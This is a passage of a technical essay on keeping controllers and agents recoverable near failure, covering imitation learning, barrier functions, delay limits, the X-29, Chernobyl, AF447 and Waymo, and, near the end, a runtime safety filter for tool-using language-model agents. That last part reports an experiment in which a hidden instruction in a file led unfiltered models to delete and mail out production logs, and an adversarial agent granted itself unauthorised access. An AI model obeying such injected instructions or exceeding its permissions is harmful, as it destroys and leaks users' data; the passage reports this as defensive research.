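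Suppose the imitator responds to x₁ with a control b·x₁. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + b in the first system and by b − 0.875 in the second. No value of b brings both factors between −1 and 1. With the best compromise, b ≈ −0.31, the magnitude of x₁ still grows by a factor of about 1.19 per step in both systems, so a copying error of 0.0001 exceeds 0.5 after 50 steps. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert.

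In the general theorem, the imitator's error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem assumes that:

- The imitator does not know the dynamics and cannot try anything out or question the expert.
- Its policy is smooth and depends only on the current state.
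- Any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

In experiments on a system of this kind, training increased the error in operation even as it reduced the error on held-out demonstrations. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. Policies outside the theorem's assumptions did better than plain copying, especially those that committed to several actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system's own stability, which reduces errors while each group of actions runs.

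Unstable systems provide no such help. For these systems, the paper proves a factor of 2^H for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, whatever form its policy takes. The proof requires enough state variables, at least 43 for 100 steps. Several strategies avoid the problem in one unstable system with a single state variable, so the result does not rule out imitation in the running example.

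The same paper shows that plain copying works if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations cover a sufficiently broad range of states. The bound on the copying error then grows only in proportion to H. Random perturbations during the demonstrations can provide the needed coverage of states. Someone has to disturb the expert deliberately in the states where the imitator will need to recover, but the data need not come from beyond the failure boundary.

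### Leaving room for model error

Engineers have long dealt with inexact models by proving safety for a whole range of them. If the growth rate in the example is between 0.9 and 1.25, the interval |x| ≤ 0.64 is safe for every value in that range. If the true rate is 1, this interval leaves out a fifth of the recoverable set.

Kaypak and colleagues, whose planner learns its dynamics and its barrier function together, derive a similar condition for learned models. Call the amount by which an action exceeds the barrier requirement its slack. The requirement holds for the real system if

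slack ≥ L·(ε₁ + ε₂)

where L limits how steeply the barrier function can change, ε₁ is the error in the predicted average of the next state, and ε₂ is the error in its predicted spread.

The example shows why this is most demanding at the edge. At |x| = 0.8, full reverse only just meets the requirement, so any underestimate of the growth rate invalidates the certificate. The barrier 0.41 − x² has its edge at |x| ≈ 0.64, where the slack under the wrong model is 0.205. An error of 0.25 in the growth rate uses up exactly that slack.

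This is a sound answer to sceptics if someone can supply the error bound. Kaypak and colleagues take ε₁ and ε₂ as given, and their training encourages slack at states the agent has visited. Near the boundary, the error bound has to come from physics, an assumption about how quickly the dynamics can change, or data collected there.

### Exploring outwards from known states

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agent can collect those data gradually. The method models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar. The agent starts with a controller that is safe in a small region. It finds the largest region in which a Lyapunov function decreases for every model within the error bars. Among the actions that keep it in that region, it tries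 the one it is least certain about. The new data narrow the error bars, which lets the region grow. In a simulated pendulum task, the agent enlarged its safe region and improved its controller without letting the pendulum fall.

Suppose that in the example the true growth rate is 1.25. The agent initially knows only that the rate lies between 0.5 and 2, so it can safely use |x| ≤ 0.4. At the edge of this interval, it measures its velocity 100 times, with independent random disturbances spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. If its estimate is close to the truth, an error bar of three standard errors puts the growth rate below 1.34 and extends the interval to |x| ≤ 0.60. Another 100 measurements at the new edge extend it to 0.62. The limit approaches 0.64 and can pass it only if the error bar is wrong.

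No step requires data from outside the recoverable set, let alone from beyond the failure boundary. Chen and Hazan's lower bound does not apply, because the agent starts with a working controller. The method does depend on its assumptions about noise and smoothness. If the agent knows only that |w| ≤ 0.2, and the disturbances happen to be zero throughout, the interval stops growing at |x| = 0.48. The extension from 0.4 to 0.60 also relied on the dynamics being linear. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow nonlinear dynamics but need a known limit on how irregular those dynamics can be, and an agent cannot confirm such a limit for states it has not visited.

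### Keeping the agent near its data

If a model is reliable only near its training data, a controller could keep the agent near that data, but it would have to look more than one step ahead. Otherwise, the agent may enter a familiar state from which every path leads to unfamiliar ones, just as an agent that avoids failure one step at a time may enter a state from which failure is inevitable.

Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains a remedy, the Lyapunov density model. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a, and let s′ be the next state. The model is the function G that satisfies

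G(s, a) = max { −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

A low G means the agent can stay in states that the data covers well from then on. The controller allows only actions with G below a chosen threshold. The equation has the same form as the reachability recursion for the recoverable set, with lack of data in place of failure.

Suppose the data in the example are plentiful up to |x| = 1.5 and there is no disturbance. A one-step rule would let the agent go to x = 1.2, which is outside the recoverable set. From there, even at full reverse, the state leaves the range covered by the data after 0.9 seconds. The Lyapunov density model excludes every state beyond |x| = 1.

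A simulated one-legged hopping robot fell over when the threshold tolerated too little data, because the controller exploited errors in its model, and stood still when the threshold required too much. Computing G exactly also requires the true dynamics and data distribution. If an agent learns G from samples instead, the original problem returns, because the learned G may also be wrong in unfamiliar states. According to Kang, a guarantee still holds in this case but weakens as the learning errors grow. In experiments that included the hopper, a simulated lunar lander and blood glucose control, the learned version still did better than one-step density limits.

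This approach needs no data from beyond the failure boundary, and in one respect such data make it less safe. A robot that has fallen can lie on the floor indefinitely, so if the recordings contain enough falls, lying there becomes a familiar state for the model. Staying in familiar states protects the agent from model error, but the designer still has to specify separately what counts as failure.

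### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

Conformal prediction gives a limit on model error without assuming a particular error distribution. An engineer records the model's largest error in each of n test runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate ε, the limit is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The next run exceeds that limit with probability at most ε, provided it comes from the same distribution as the test runs. A controller can use the limit as its margin for model error. A permitted failure rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 test runs.

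The guarantee holds only on average over runs, which makes it less useful near failure. If 1 percent of runs come close to the boundary, a limit that is allowed to be wrong in 5 percent of runs could be wrong in every one of those and still be valid. The agent also uses the limit to help choose where to go, so later runs may not resemble the test runs. Engineers can calibrate separately on runs that approach the boundary, but they must first collect enough of these runs, which need not cross it.

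### Measured violations and the need for labelled failures

Kaypak and colleagues used simulations to measure how often learned agents leave the safe set when they start without knowing the dynamics or the obstacles. They tested three vehicle models on two courses, and each result covers 1,000 episodes with five separately trained agents.

| Method | Episodes with a violation, lowest to highest across six tasks |
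|---|---|
| Planner with a learned barrier function | 0% |
| Planner with a learned safety classifier | 0–10.5% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0–5.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with an adjustable penalty | 0–15.2% |
| Constrained update projection | 9.0–23.4% |

The two planners learn similar models of the dynamics, but one uses a classifier for safety and the other uses a barrier function. The classifier only labels predicted states as safe or unsafe, while the barrier function also limits how quickly the agent may approach danger. The planners' results differed in only one task, where the classifier planner failed in about one episode in ten. Constrained policy optimisation had few violations partly because it achieved little, reaching its goal in 0.3 percent of episodes on the hardest course.

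All the episodes had the same kind of noise as training, so the barrier planner's perfect record does not show how it would perform if the dynamics changed.

The planner also needs examples of unsafe states, because it learns the boundary of the safe set from states labelled safe or unsafe. Its probability bounds apply to real collisions only if the learned safe set lies inside the true one. A simulated laser scanner provides the labels by checking whether the robot's body would overlap an obstacle at nearby positions, so the robot does not have to hit obstacles to learn where they are. The learned boundary was slightly conservative, partly because the agent had seen few states near it.

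For the vehicle with momentum, checking for overlap is not enough, because a robot moving at 1.5 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s² needs 0.375 m to stop. Kaypak and colleagues therefore enlarged the robot's outline in proportion to the square of its approach speed before checking for overlap. Braking distance also grows with the square of speed, so the designers supplied part of the recoverable set themselves. They name the need for complex sensors as a limitation. A laser scanner can detect a wall from a distance but not the angle at which a wing stalls, so stall labels have to come from wind-tunnel tests, simulations or aircraft that have already stalled.

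## When no controller can recover in time

An agent with perfect sensors and an exact model can still fail if it reacts too late or its motor is too weak. These limits on reaction time and motor strength come from the machine and its surroundings, so training cannot remove them. An engineer who calculates them can tell whether a failing agent learned badly or was given an impossible task.

### Acting too late

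Take dx/dt = px + u, where p is the rate at which deviations grow, and leave out the motor limit and the disturbance for now. Suppose the control takes effect τ seconds late. With proportional feedback, the system becomes

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Its solutions are combinations of terms e^(st), where s satisfies

s = p − k·e^(−sτ)

The loop is stable if every such s has a negative real part. Without delay, s = p − k, so k must exceed p. As the delay grows, the loop stays stable until some s reaches the imaginary axis at s = iω. Separating the real and imaginary parts at that point gives

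k·cos(ωτ) = p and k·sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/p, or

pτ = ωτ / tan(ωτ)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90° is larger than the angle in radians, so the right-hand side is below 1. Every gain therefore fails at some delay shorter than 1/p, and proportional feedback can stabilise the system only if pτ < 1. A controller that reacts 2 seconds late needs p < 0.5, so it cannot stabilise a process that doubles in less than about 1.4 seconds.

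In the running example, p = 1 and the delay limit is one second. With a gain of k = 3, the loop becomes unstable at a delay of 0.44 seconds; lower gains tolerate longer delays. For stability, k must lie between 1 and 2.54 at a delay of 0.5 seconds, and between 1 and 1.17 at 0.9 seconds. But a barely stable loop is of little use, because a steady push of 0.2 moves the state to 0.2/(k − 1). At a delay of 0.9 seconds, that is at least 1.19, and the real motor cannot hold the system there.

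A neural network that receives only the latest measurement has the same limit. Close to x = 0, any smooth policy behaves like proportional feedback, so no choice of weights can make the example system settle at zero if the delay exceeds one second.

### What more complex feedback gains

A controller with memory can tolerate a longer delay than a proportional controller. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied a single linear controller with fixed settings that must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. For a plant with one real unstable growth rate p, they proved that this maximum cannot exceed 2/p, twice the proportional limit. Some controllers come arbitrarily close to this bound, but Middleton and Miller warn that the one in their proof may have poor margins and is not meant for practical use.

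The bound is lower for plants that initially respond in the wrong direction, as an aircraft does when it sinks before climbing. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives an example in which the bound is 2/p − 2/z, where a smaller z means the wrong-way response is slower and harder to control. As z approaches p, the tolerable delay shrinks to zero.

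If the delay is constant and known, the controller can predict its way around it. It remembers the commands that have not yet taken effect and calculates where the state will be when the next one does:

x̂(t + τ) = e^(pτ)·x(t) + the combined effect of the commands already sent

A predictor-based controller applies ordinary feedback to its prediction of the system's state. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) proves that this kind of feedback makes the unstable part of a heated, reacting medium decay exponentially despite the delay. In the linear theory, a known delay can be of any length. Middleton and Miller also cite time-varying controllers that tolerate any chosen range of unknown delays.

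When a controller predicts ahead to make up for the delay, the factor e^(pτ) multiplies sensor errors too. With p = 1 and a delay of 2 seconds, a measurement error of 0.05 becomes a forecast error of 0.37. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that, with any linear controller, the loop amplifies measurement noise by at least e^(pτ) at its worst frequency.

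Balancing a stick on one hand illustrates the result, assuming a delay of about 0.3 seconds between seeing and acting. Short sticks fall faster, and the formula gives a minimum amplification of about 20 for a 15 cm stick, compared with about 2.6 for a 1.5 m stick. The minimum also depends on where the person looks. For the long stick, it rises to about 16 if the person watches a point 0.5 m above the hand, so a badly placed sensor can make the long stick nearly as hard to balance as the short one.

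Restoring the motor limit and the disturbance produces a limit for every controller, linear or not. In the running example, a steady push of 0.2 takes the state from rest to

0.2·(e^τ − 1)

before any response can arrive. Full reverse can rescue the system only if this is at most 0.8, so the delay cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.6 seconds. Acting in advance does not help, because the push could come from either side.

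| Controller for the running example | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| u = −3x, no motor limit | 0.44 s |
| Best proportional feedback, no motor limit | 1 s |
| Best fixed linear controller, unknown delay, no motor limit | 2 s |
| Predictor, known delay, no motor limit or disturbance | no limit |
| Any controller, with the motor limit and worst disturbance | 1.6 s |

### Bode's integral

Delay, sensors, motors and flexible structures all keep a controller from responding quickly. Engineers describe their combined effect by the range of frequencies over which the control loop behaves as designed.

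Let S(iω) be the loop's sensitivity, the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance of frequency ω. Feedback reduces the disturbance where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a conservation law for this quantity in the 1940s. Its later extension to unstable systems is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π · (sum of the unstable growth rates)

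For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies requires an equal amplification at others on this logarithmic scale. For an unstable system, the amplification must exceed the reduction. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

The law applies only to loops whose response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, as it does in any real machine. The running example with u = −3x and an instantaneous motor doesn't meet this condition, so |S| is below 1 at every frequency without breaking the law. With a motor lag of just 0.05 seconds, the law applies, and feedback reduces disturbances slower than 3.2 radians per second but amplifies faster ones by up to 13 percent.

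Stein (2003) made this law the subject of *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture first delivered in 1989. Stein, who designed flight controls at Honeywell, objected to the argument that a designer can spread the amplification thinly over an endless range of high frequencies. That would require the loop to follow its design precisely at frequencies where nobody knows how the hardware behaves. All useful shaping has to happen below some available bandwidth Ω. Spreading the amplification evenly over that range gives the lowest possible peak:

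max |S| ≥ e^(πp/Ω)

With p = 1, the floor is 1.37 for a bandwidth of 10 radians per second and 4.8 for a bandwidth of 2. At the lower bandwidth, an error of about a fifth in the loop's response at its most sensitive frequency can make the loop unstable. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable growth rate.

### The X-29

Stein's main example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. In some conditions its pitch diverged at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and asked for good performance up to Ω₁ = 3. If S rises steadily to its peak at Ω₁ and stays there up to Ω, Bode's integral gives

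peak = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ω) = e^((18.85 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

Stein gives this peak as about 1.75. A version of the loop that could be built had a phase margin of 35°, short of the usual military requirement of 45°. By the same formula, a peak low enough to guarantee 45° would need a bandwidth of about 82 radians per second. Several design teams argued for years over who was making a mistake before they accepted that no controller could meet the specification with that hardware. The aircraft flew with relaxed requirements and completed 374 test flights without incident.

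Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked these figures against detailed NASA models and found the value of 40 reasonable, but not for Stein's reasons. Stein attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computers. Grauer traced it to the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second, and to a part of the control law that compensated for them. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, although Stein treated it as a property of the hardware alone.

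The real margins were also worse than Stein's estimate. In the most unstable condition Grauer modelled, with a growth rate of 5.1, the peak was 2.7, and the loop tolerated a gain increase of only 5 dB. Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft that is about half as unstable but has a more flexible structure. The estimated peaks were too low, but direct calculation showed acceptable gain and phase margins. Bode's law itself held exactly in Grauer's test, but the simplified shape that Stein assumed for S is too crude for detailed design. It can still give early warning that a specification may be out of reach.

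### Motors and control rods that move too slowly

Many actuators have a limit on how fast their force can change, as well as on how large it can be. An actuator whose force can change by at most R units per second can follow an oscillation of amplitude A only up to a frequency of R/A radians per second. If the limit for the motor in the example is 4 units per second, it can follow corrections of amplitude 0.1 up to 40 radians per second, but full-strength corrections only up to 4. Bode's floor is then about 1.08 for the small corrections and about 2.2 for the full-strength ones. These values are only a rough guide, because Bode's integral applies to linear systems, but they show that the controller is slowest when it needs the largest corrections.

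In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller with such a limit, small commands produced large but stable responses. Once a command was big enough to reach the limit, a slightly bigger one made the aircraft diverge. Tests with ordinary commands would not have shown how close the aircraft was to diverging.

Stein links the same mechanism to the Swedish Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable as the X-29. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 after oscillations that involved saturated actuators. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, before a further redesign succeeded.

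The lecture's last case is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. The water in the reactor absorbed neutrons, so the reaction strengthened when steam replaced water, which produced more steam. Other effects outweighed this at full power, but at low power the reactor was unstable. The rules banned sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. While preparing an electrical test, the operators let the power fall to 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing control rods until only six to eight remained in the core, although the rules required 30. They also disabled some of the automatic shutdown circuits.

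When the test began, steam built up, and the automatic controller inserted its rods at full speed, but power kept rising. From the recorded power, Stein estimates a growth rate between 1.5 and 2 per second, which would take the reactor from 200 megawatts to the estimated peak of 300,000 in four to five seconds. Stein compares this rate to that of a falling 10-foot broomstick. The comparison is accurate because the tilt of such a stick grows at about 1.8 per second. A person can balance a stick that long, so some controller could have kept up with the reactor's growth rate, but the reactor had too little control available, and that control moved too slowly.

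Stein drew on a 1986 seminar and described the interpretation as simplified. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 reassessment put more of the blame on the design. The rods took about 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and their graphite ends briefly strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. Stein believed that an automatic shutdown could have saved the plant even shortly before the test. This is less certain with the rods so far out, because the emergency shutdown may have increased power at first.

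### Handing over to a crew

The Chernobyl operators had moved the reactor into a state where its fallback no longer worked. A fallback can also fail because the fault that triggers it weakens it.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority, traces the sequence of events to ice crystals that blocked the airspeed probes. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from their normal mode to alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation notes in its account of the report that the system was working as designed. Alternate law offers less protection against leaving the flight envelope, so the pilots took over with less automatic help than usual.

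The pilots then destabilised the flight path with their control inputs and did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left its flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot at the controls had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

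The aircraft was still within its flight envelope when the autopilot disconnected, so a prepared crew could probably have kept it there. With unreliable instruments and little warning, this crew could recover from far fewer states than the aircraft itself allowed. An analysis that treated "the pilot takes over" as a safe outcome would have missed this difference.

Simpler backup controllers can have a similar weakness. In the most unstable condition Grauer modelled, the X-29's normal controller could lose 54 percent of its loop gain before becoming unstable, while its analogue backup could lose only 39 percent.

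### Stopping on a freeway

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its usual fallback is to stop, which is often safe on a quiet street but can be dangerous on a freeway. A car travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) and braking gently at 3 m/s² takes about 140 m and 10 seconds to stop, and is then an obstacle to the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard at 6 m/s², needs about 114 m to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is closer than that, the car may be hit even though it stopped as intended.

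A driverless car can cause trouble even when it stops carefully. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo driverless taxi that came to a closed road beside a freeway ramp. Its only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars then used only with a human driver, so it pulled over in an area marked off by cones. Other vehicles, including five more Waymos, followed it into the closure, and staff took up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

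More recent freeway problems arose because cars kept going. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

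Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over similar failures. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it resumed freeway service in July, and the new incidents followed despite its corrections. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the cars' crash rate per mile has been falling. Cars with a low average crash rate can still behave poorly in rare situations, which are the concern of the department's order.

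These incidents show why stopping alone could not have been enough, though they are not evidence that stopping failed. A car that recognises a closure only on reaching it can stop in a live lane, stop among the workers or drive on, and each option endangers someone. It has a good option only if it recognises the closure early enough to change lanes or leave the freeway. Waymo's immediate response was to suspend freeway rides in its other cities as well, which keeps the cars on streets where stopping is usually less dangerous.

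### Staying where the fallback works

An agent must therefore stay within the set of states from which its actual fallback can succeed, which may be much smaller than the recoverable set. Sha's Simplex architecture already makes this kind of check, but the check is only as accurate as its description of the fallback. That description has to include the time the fallback needs to take over and anything the triggering fault has disabled.

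Suppose that in the running example the fallback takes T seconds to act and the motor is off in the meantime. The worst disturbance carries a state x to (x + 0.2)·e^T − 0.2, which must not exceed 0.8. The agent must therefore hand over while

|x| ≤ e^(−T) − 0.2

| Time before the fallback acts | Last safe point for handover |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 |
| 0.5 s | 0.41 |
| 1 s | 0.17 |
| 1.6 s | 0.00 |

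If the fault also halves the motor's strength, the limit is 0.30 for an immediate handover and 0.10 for one delayed by half a second. An agent that waits until x = 0.7 to ask for help is too late in either case, even though a healthy motor at full reverse could still have saved it.

Designers should also enforce this limit with equipment. Stein criticises Chernobyl's designers for relying on written rules to keep the reactor out of its unstable range when reliable hardware could have done so. For a driverless car, the equivalent is to restrict which roads it may enter, based on where it can stop or pull off safely and how far ahead it can detect a closure.

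Sometimes no state is safe for handover. In the example, this happens when the fallback needs more than 1.6 seconds, and a better-trained agent would not change it. The designer then has to speed up the fallback, reduce the disturbances, slow the process or fit a stronger motor. Doubling the motor's strength extends the tolerable delay only from 1.6 to 2.3 seconds, because deviations grow exponentially.

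## Whether language-model agents can meet these requirements

Every system so far has a state that an engineer can at least define as a set of numbers, such as an angle, a speed or a reactor's power. A language-model agent generates text, and a surrounding program runs some of it as tool calls, which are commands that read a file, send a message or make a payment. Before the requirements for behaviour near a failure boundary can apply to such an agent, someone has to decide what its state is, how that state changes, and which states count as failure.

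### State, dynamics and failure for an agent that writes text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) defines the state s as the true condition of whatever the agent affects, such as the position of a car or the balance of a bank account. The dynamics describe how that condition changes after a program converts the agent's text into an action. The agent reads only text descriptions of s, so it has to infer s from recent descriptions and its own earlier replies, as far back as its context window reaches.

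Failure is a set of world states, and a function ℓ(s) gives the distance from state s to that set. In the running example, dx/dt = x + u + w, this function is ℓ(x) = 2 − |x|. For a shopping agent that must leave its user enough to live on, ℓ is the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. Under this definition, no sentence is a failure in itself, even a rude one, but a polite, well-formed order for a television may cause failure by spending money the user needs to live on.

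The agent produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the world changes only when the reply is complete. The distance to failure therefore stays constant for many steps and then jumps. Nagumo's condition assumes a continuous path, but a single call can delete the database. The step-by-step recursion for the recoverable set still works, since it requires only that some action lead to another recoverable state.

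### The language model as a slow supervisor

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the language model out of the fast control loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which the model sets goals, limits or controller settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with its own stability proof acts every few milliseconds. Between the model's replies, the controller keeps using the last settings it received.

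Du and Chan translate each weakness of the language model into a problem that engineers already know from controlling machines over a network. The time the model takes to reply is a delay, a failed call is a lost packet, and the limited precision of numbers written as text is a rounding error. A plausible but wrong output counts as a disturbance. If θ* is the ideal setting, the model returns

θ = θ* + e

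where e is its error. Suppose the controller's output changes by at most L times any change in its settings. Then the error alters the control by at most L·|e|, and input-to-state stability limits how far the state can stray as a result.

In the running example, let the language model choose a target r, and let the controller be u = −3x + 2r. Leaving out the motor limit,

dx/dt = −2(x − r) + w

so L = 2 and the state settles within 0.1 of the target. If the ideal target is 0.2 and the model returns 0.5, the state is in the wrong place but still recoverable. If the model returns 1.5, the real motor first drives the state outwards and then proves too weak to hold it. Starting from zero with no disturbance, the state passes the point of no return at x = 1 after 0.8 seconds and fails after 2.4 seconds. A supervisor that replies every ten seconds cannot correct its mistake in time.

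Du and Chan call their stability result a template rather than a theorem, because each design has to supply its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the time between replies. Those assumptions are demanding. The fast loop must be input-to-state stable, which no controller for the running example can achieve with a real motor. The error is bounded only in probability, and Du and Chan allow for a heavy tail, so very large errors may not be very rare. If one reply in a thousand is wrong enough to cause failure and the errors are independent, a supervisor that replies every ten seconds has a 94 percent chance of making at least one such error in an eight-hour shift. In surveys of several application areas, Du and Chan find no proven bound on the model's errors with a stability analysis built on it.

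A limit on the settings can make that bound unnecessary. If a simple program limits every target to |r| ≤ 0.7, the motor runs at full reverse whenever x reaches 0.8, and the interval |x| ≤ 0.8 is forward invariant for any sequence of targets. This works because the target is a number and an engineer can calculate its safe range. An agent that manages files has no fast loop underneath it and no such number to limit.

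### A certificate for tool calls

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) design a filter to bound the probability that an agent of this kind causes irreversible harm, such as deleting a database, within a task of T calls. They treat the language model as an unknown controller and prove nothing about its inner workings.

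The agent's full state is its whole transcript, which grows with every call. Engineers first reduce it to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as whether the agent has write permission, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether an irreversible call has run. Four predicates give at most 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, one of which, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the task.

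Next, engineers estimate from logs what each call does in each state. Before they look at the data, they fix a number n of uses to count for each state–action pair, and they then use exactly the first n. This precaution matters because earlier results influence how often an agent returns to a state, while a standard error formula assumes a sample size that does not depend on the results. If a pair has fewer than n logged uses, every probability distribution over its possible outcomes remains allowed. For the others, the allowed distributions are those within a distance β of the observed frequencies, where

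β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2)·R/δ ) )

Here k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state–action pairs, and δ is the permitted chance that at least one estimate is outside its range. The distance sums the differences over all outcomes, so at most β/2 of probability can move from one outcome to another.

With 1,000 logged uses, 3 possible outcomes, 50 pairs and 95 percent confidence, β is 0.13. A possible harm that never occurred in those 1,000 uses could therefore still have a probability of up to 6.6 percent per step. If an agent could repeat the call ten times, the bound would reach about 49 percent. Reducing the per-step bound to 1 percent would take about 43,500 logged uses. The 6.6 percent bound is more than twenty times looser than the 0.3 percent that a thousand failure-free tests of a single system would support, but it covers all 50 pairs at once and remains valid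 when the agent's own behaviour determines which data the log contains.

The third step combines these estimates over the whole task. Let V_k(s) be an upper bound on the probability of harm within the next k calls from state s. V_0 is 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for the others, and for each further call

V_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over allowed q of Σ q(s′)·V_(k−1)(s′)

The inner maximum shifts as much probability as the data allow towards the most dangerous outcome. The outer maximum gives the risk if the agent makes the worst call the filter permits. If V_T at the starting state is above the permitted risk, an algorithm forbids calls one at a time, favouring those that reduce the risk most for the least loss of useful actions. The algorithm always ends with a certified filter because a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk, though that filter is useless.

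The resulting theorem shows, with confidence 1 − δ over the logged data, that any agent whose executed calls all pass the filter causes harm with probability at most V_T. The calculation assumes the worst such agent, so engineers can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

### Seven agents behind one filter

Baheri and Wei first checked the bound on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. From 12,000 logged episodes, their method certified a risk of at most 7.2 percent, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9 percent. Across 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. The filter blocked about half of all state–action pairs, roughly twice as many as it would have blocked if the method could have used every logged sample.

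Baheri and Wei's second test was a simulated file system in which an agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. The agent could cause harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from a scripted agent that did neither. A filter that treated the frequencies in these logs as the true probabilities certified zero risk and permitted every action, and an adversarial agent then caused harm in every repetition. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4 of the 96 state–action pairs, and the adversarial agent caused no harm.

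Seven agents then ran behind this same filter. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, each run at two randomness settings. Each agent ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The table shows results for the scripted agent and for the language models with randomness turned off.

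| Agent | Harm, no filter | Harm, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm, which by itself supports an average harm rate below about 0.29 percent. Without the filter, the largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The mid-sized model did better with the filter because, after a blocked call, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always started with a forbidden call and never completed the task.

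These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The theorem also applies to stronger models, but a stronger agent is more likely to find a way to cause harm that the engineers' predicates don't cover.

### What the certificate assumes

The proof needs five things to be true:

- Given the predicates and the call, the rest of the transcript has no bearing on what happens next.
- Harm, once done, is permanent.
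- HALT always works and is always safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.
- Engineers have listed every possible outcome of every call.

Baheri and Wei treat the first as the main assumption and tested it on their logs. With all the predicates included, they found no violation. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, the test detected a violation in 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data. They point out that such a test can refute a set of predicates but never prove it sufficient. They also calculate that if the history can shift the outcome probabilities by up to η, measured in the same way as β, the bound on harm rises by at most Tη/2. For a ten-call task (T = 10), η = 0.02 could raise the bound by up to 10 percentage points, twice the total risk they allowed in the file system.

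Under the assumption about HALT, every state that is not yet a failure is recoverable. In the running example, this would eliminate the region between |x| = 0.8 and |x| = 2. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that edits one file at a time, but an agent halfway through moving a database, like a driverless car on a freeway, may be unable to stop safely.

Omitting a possible outcome from the list breaks the guarantee, and some outcomes are easy to overlook. If an agent can save a script that another program runs overnight, the "write" call can cause a deletion hours after the task has ended. Listing extra outcomes never breaks the guarantee, but it loosens the bound.

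### Guardrails that recover instead of refusing

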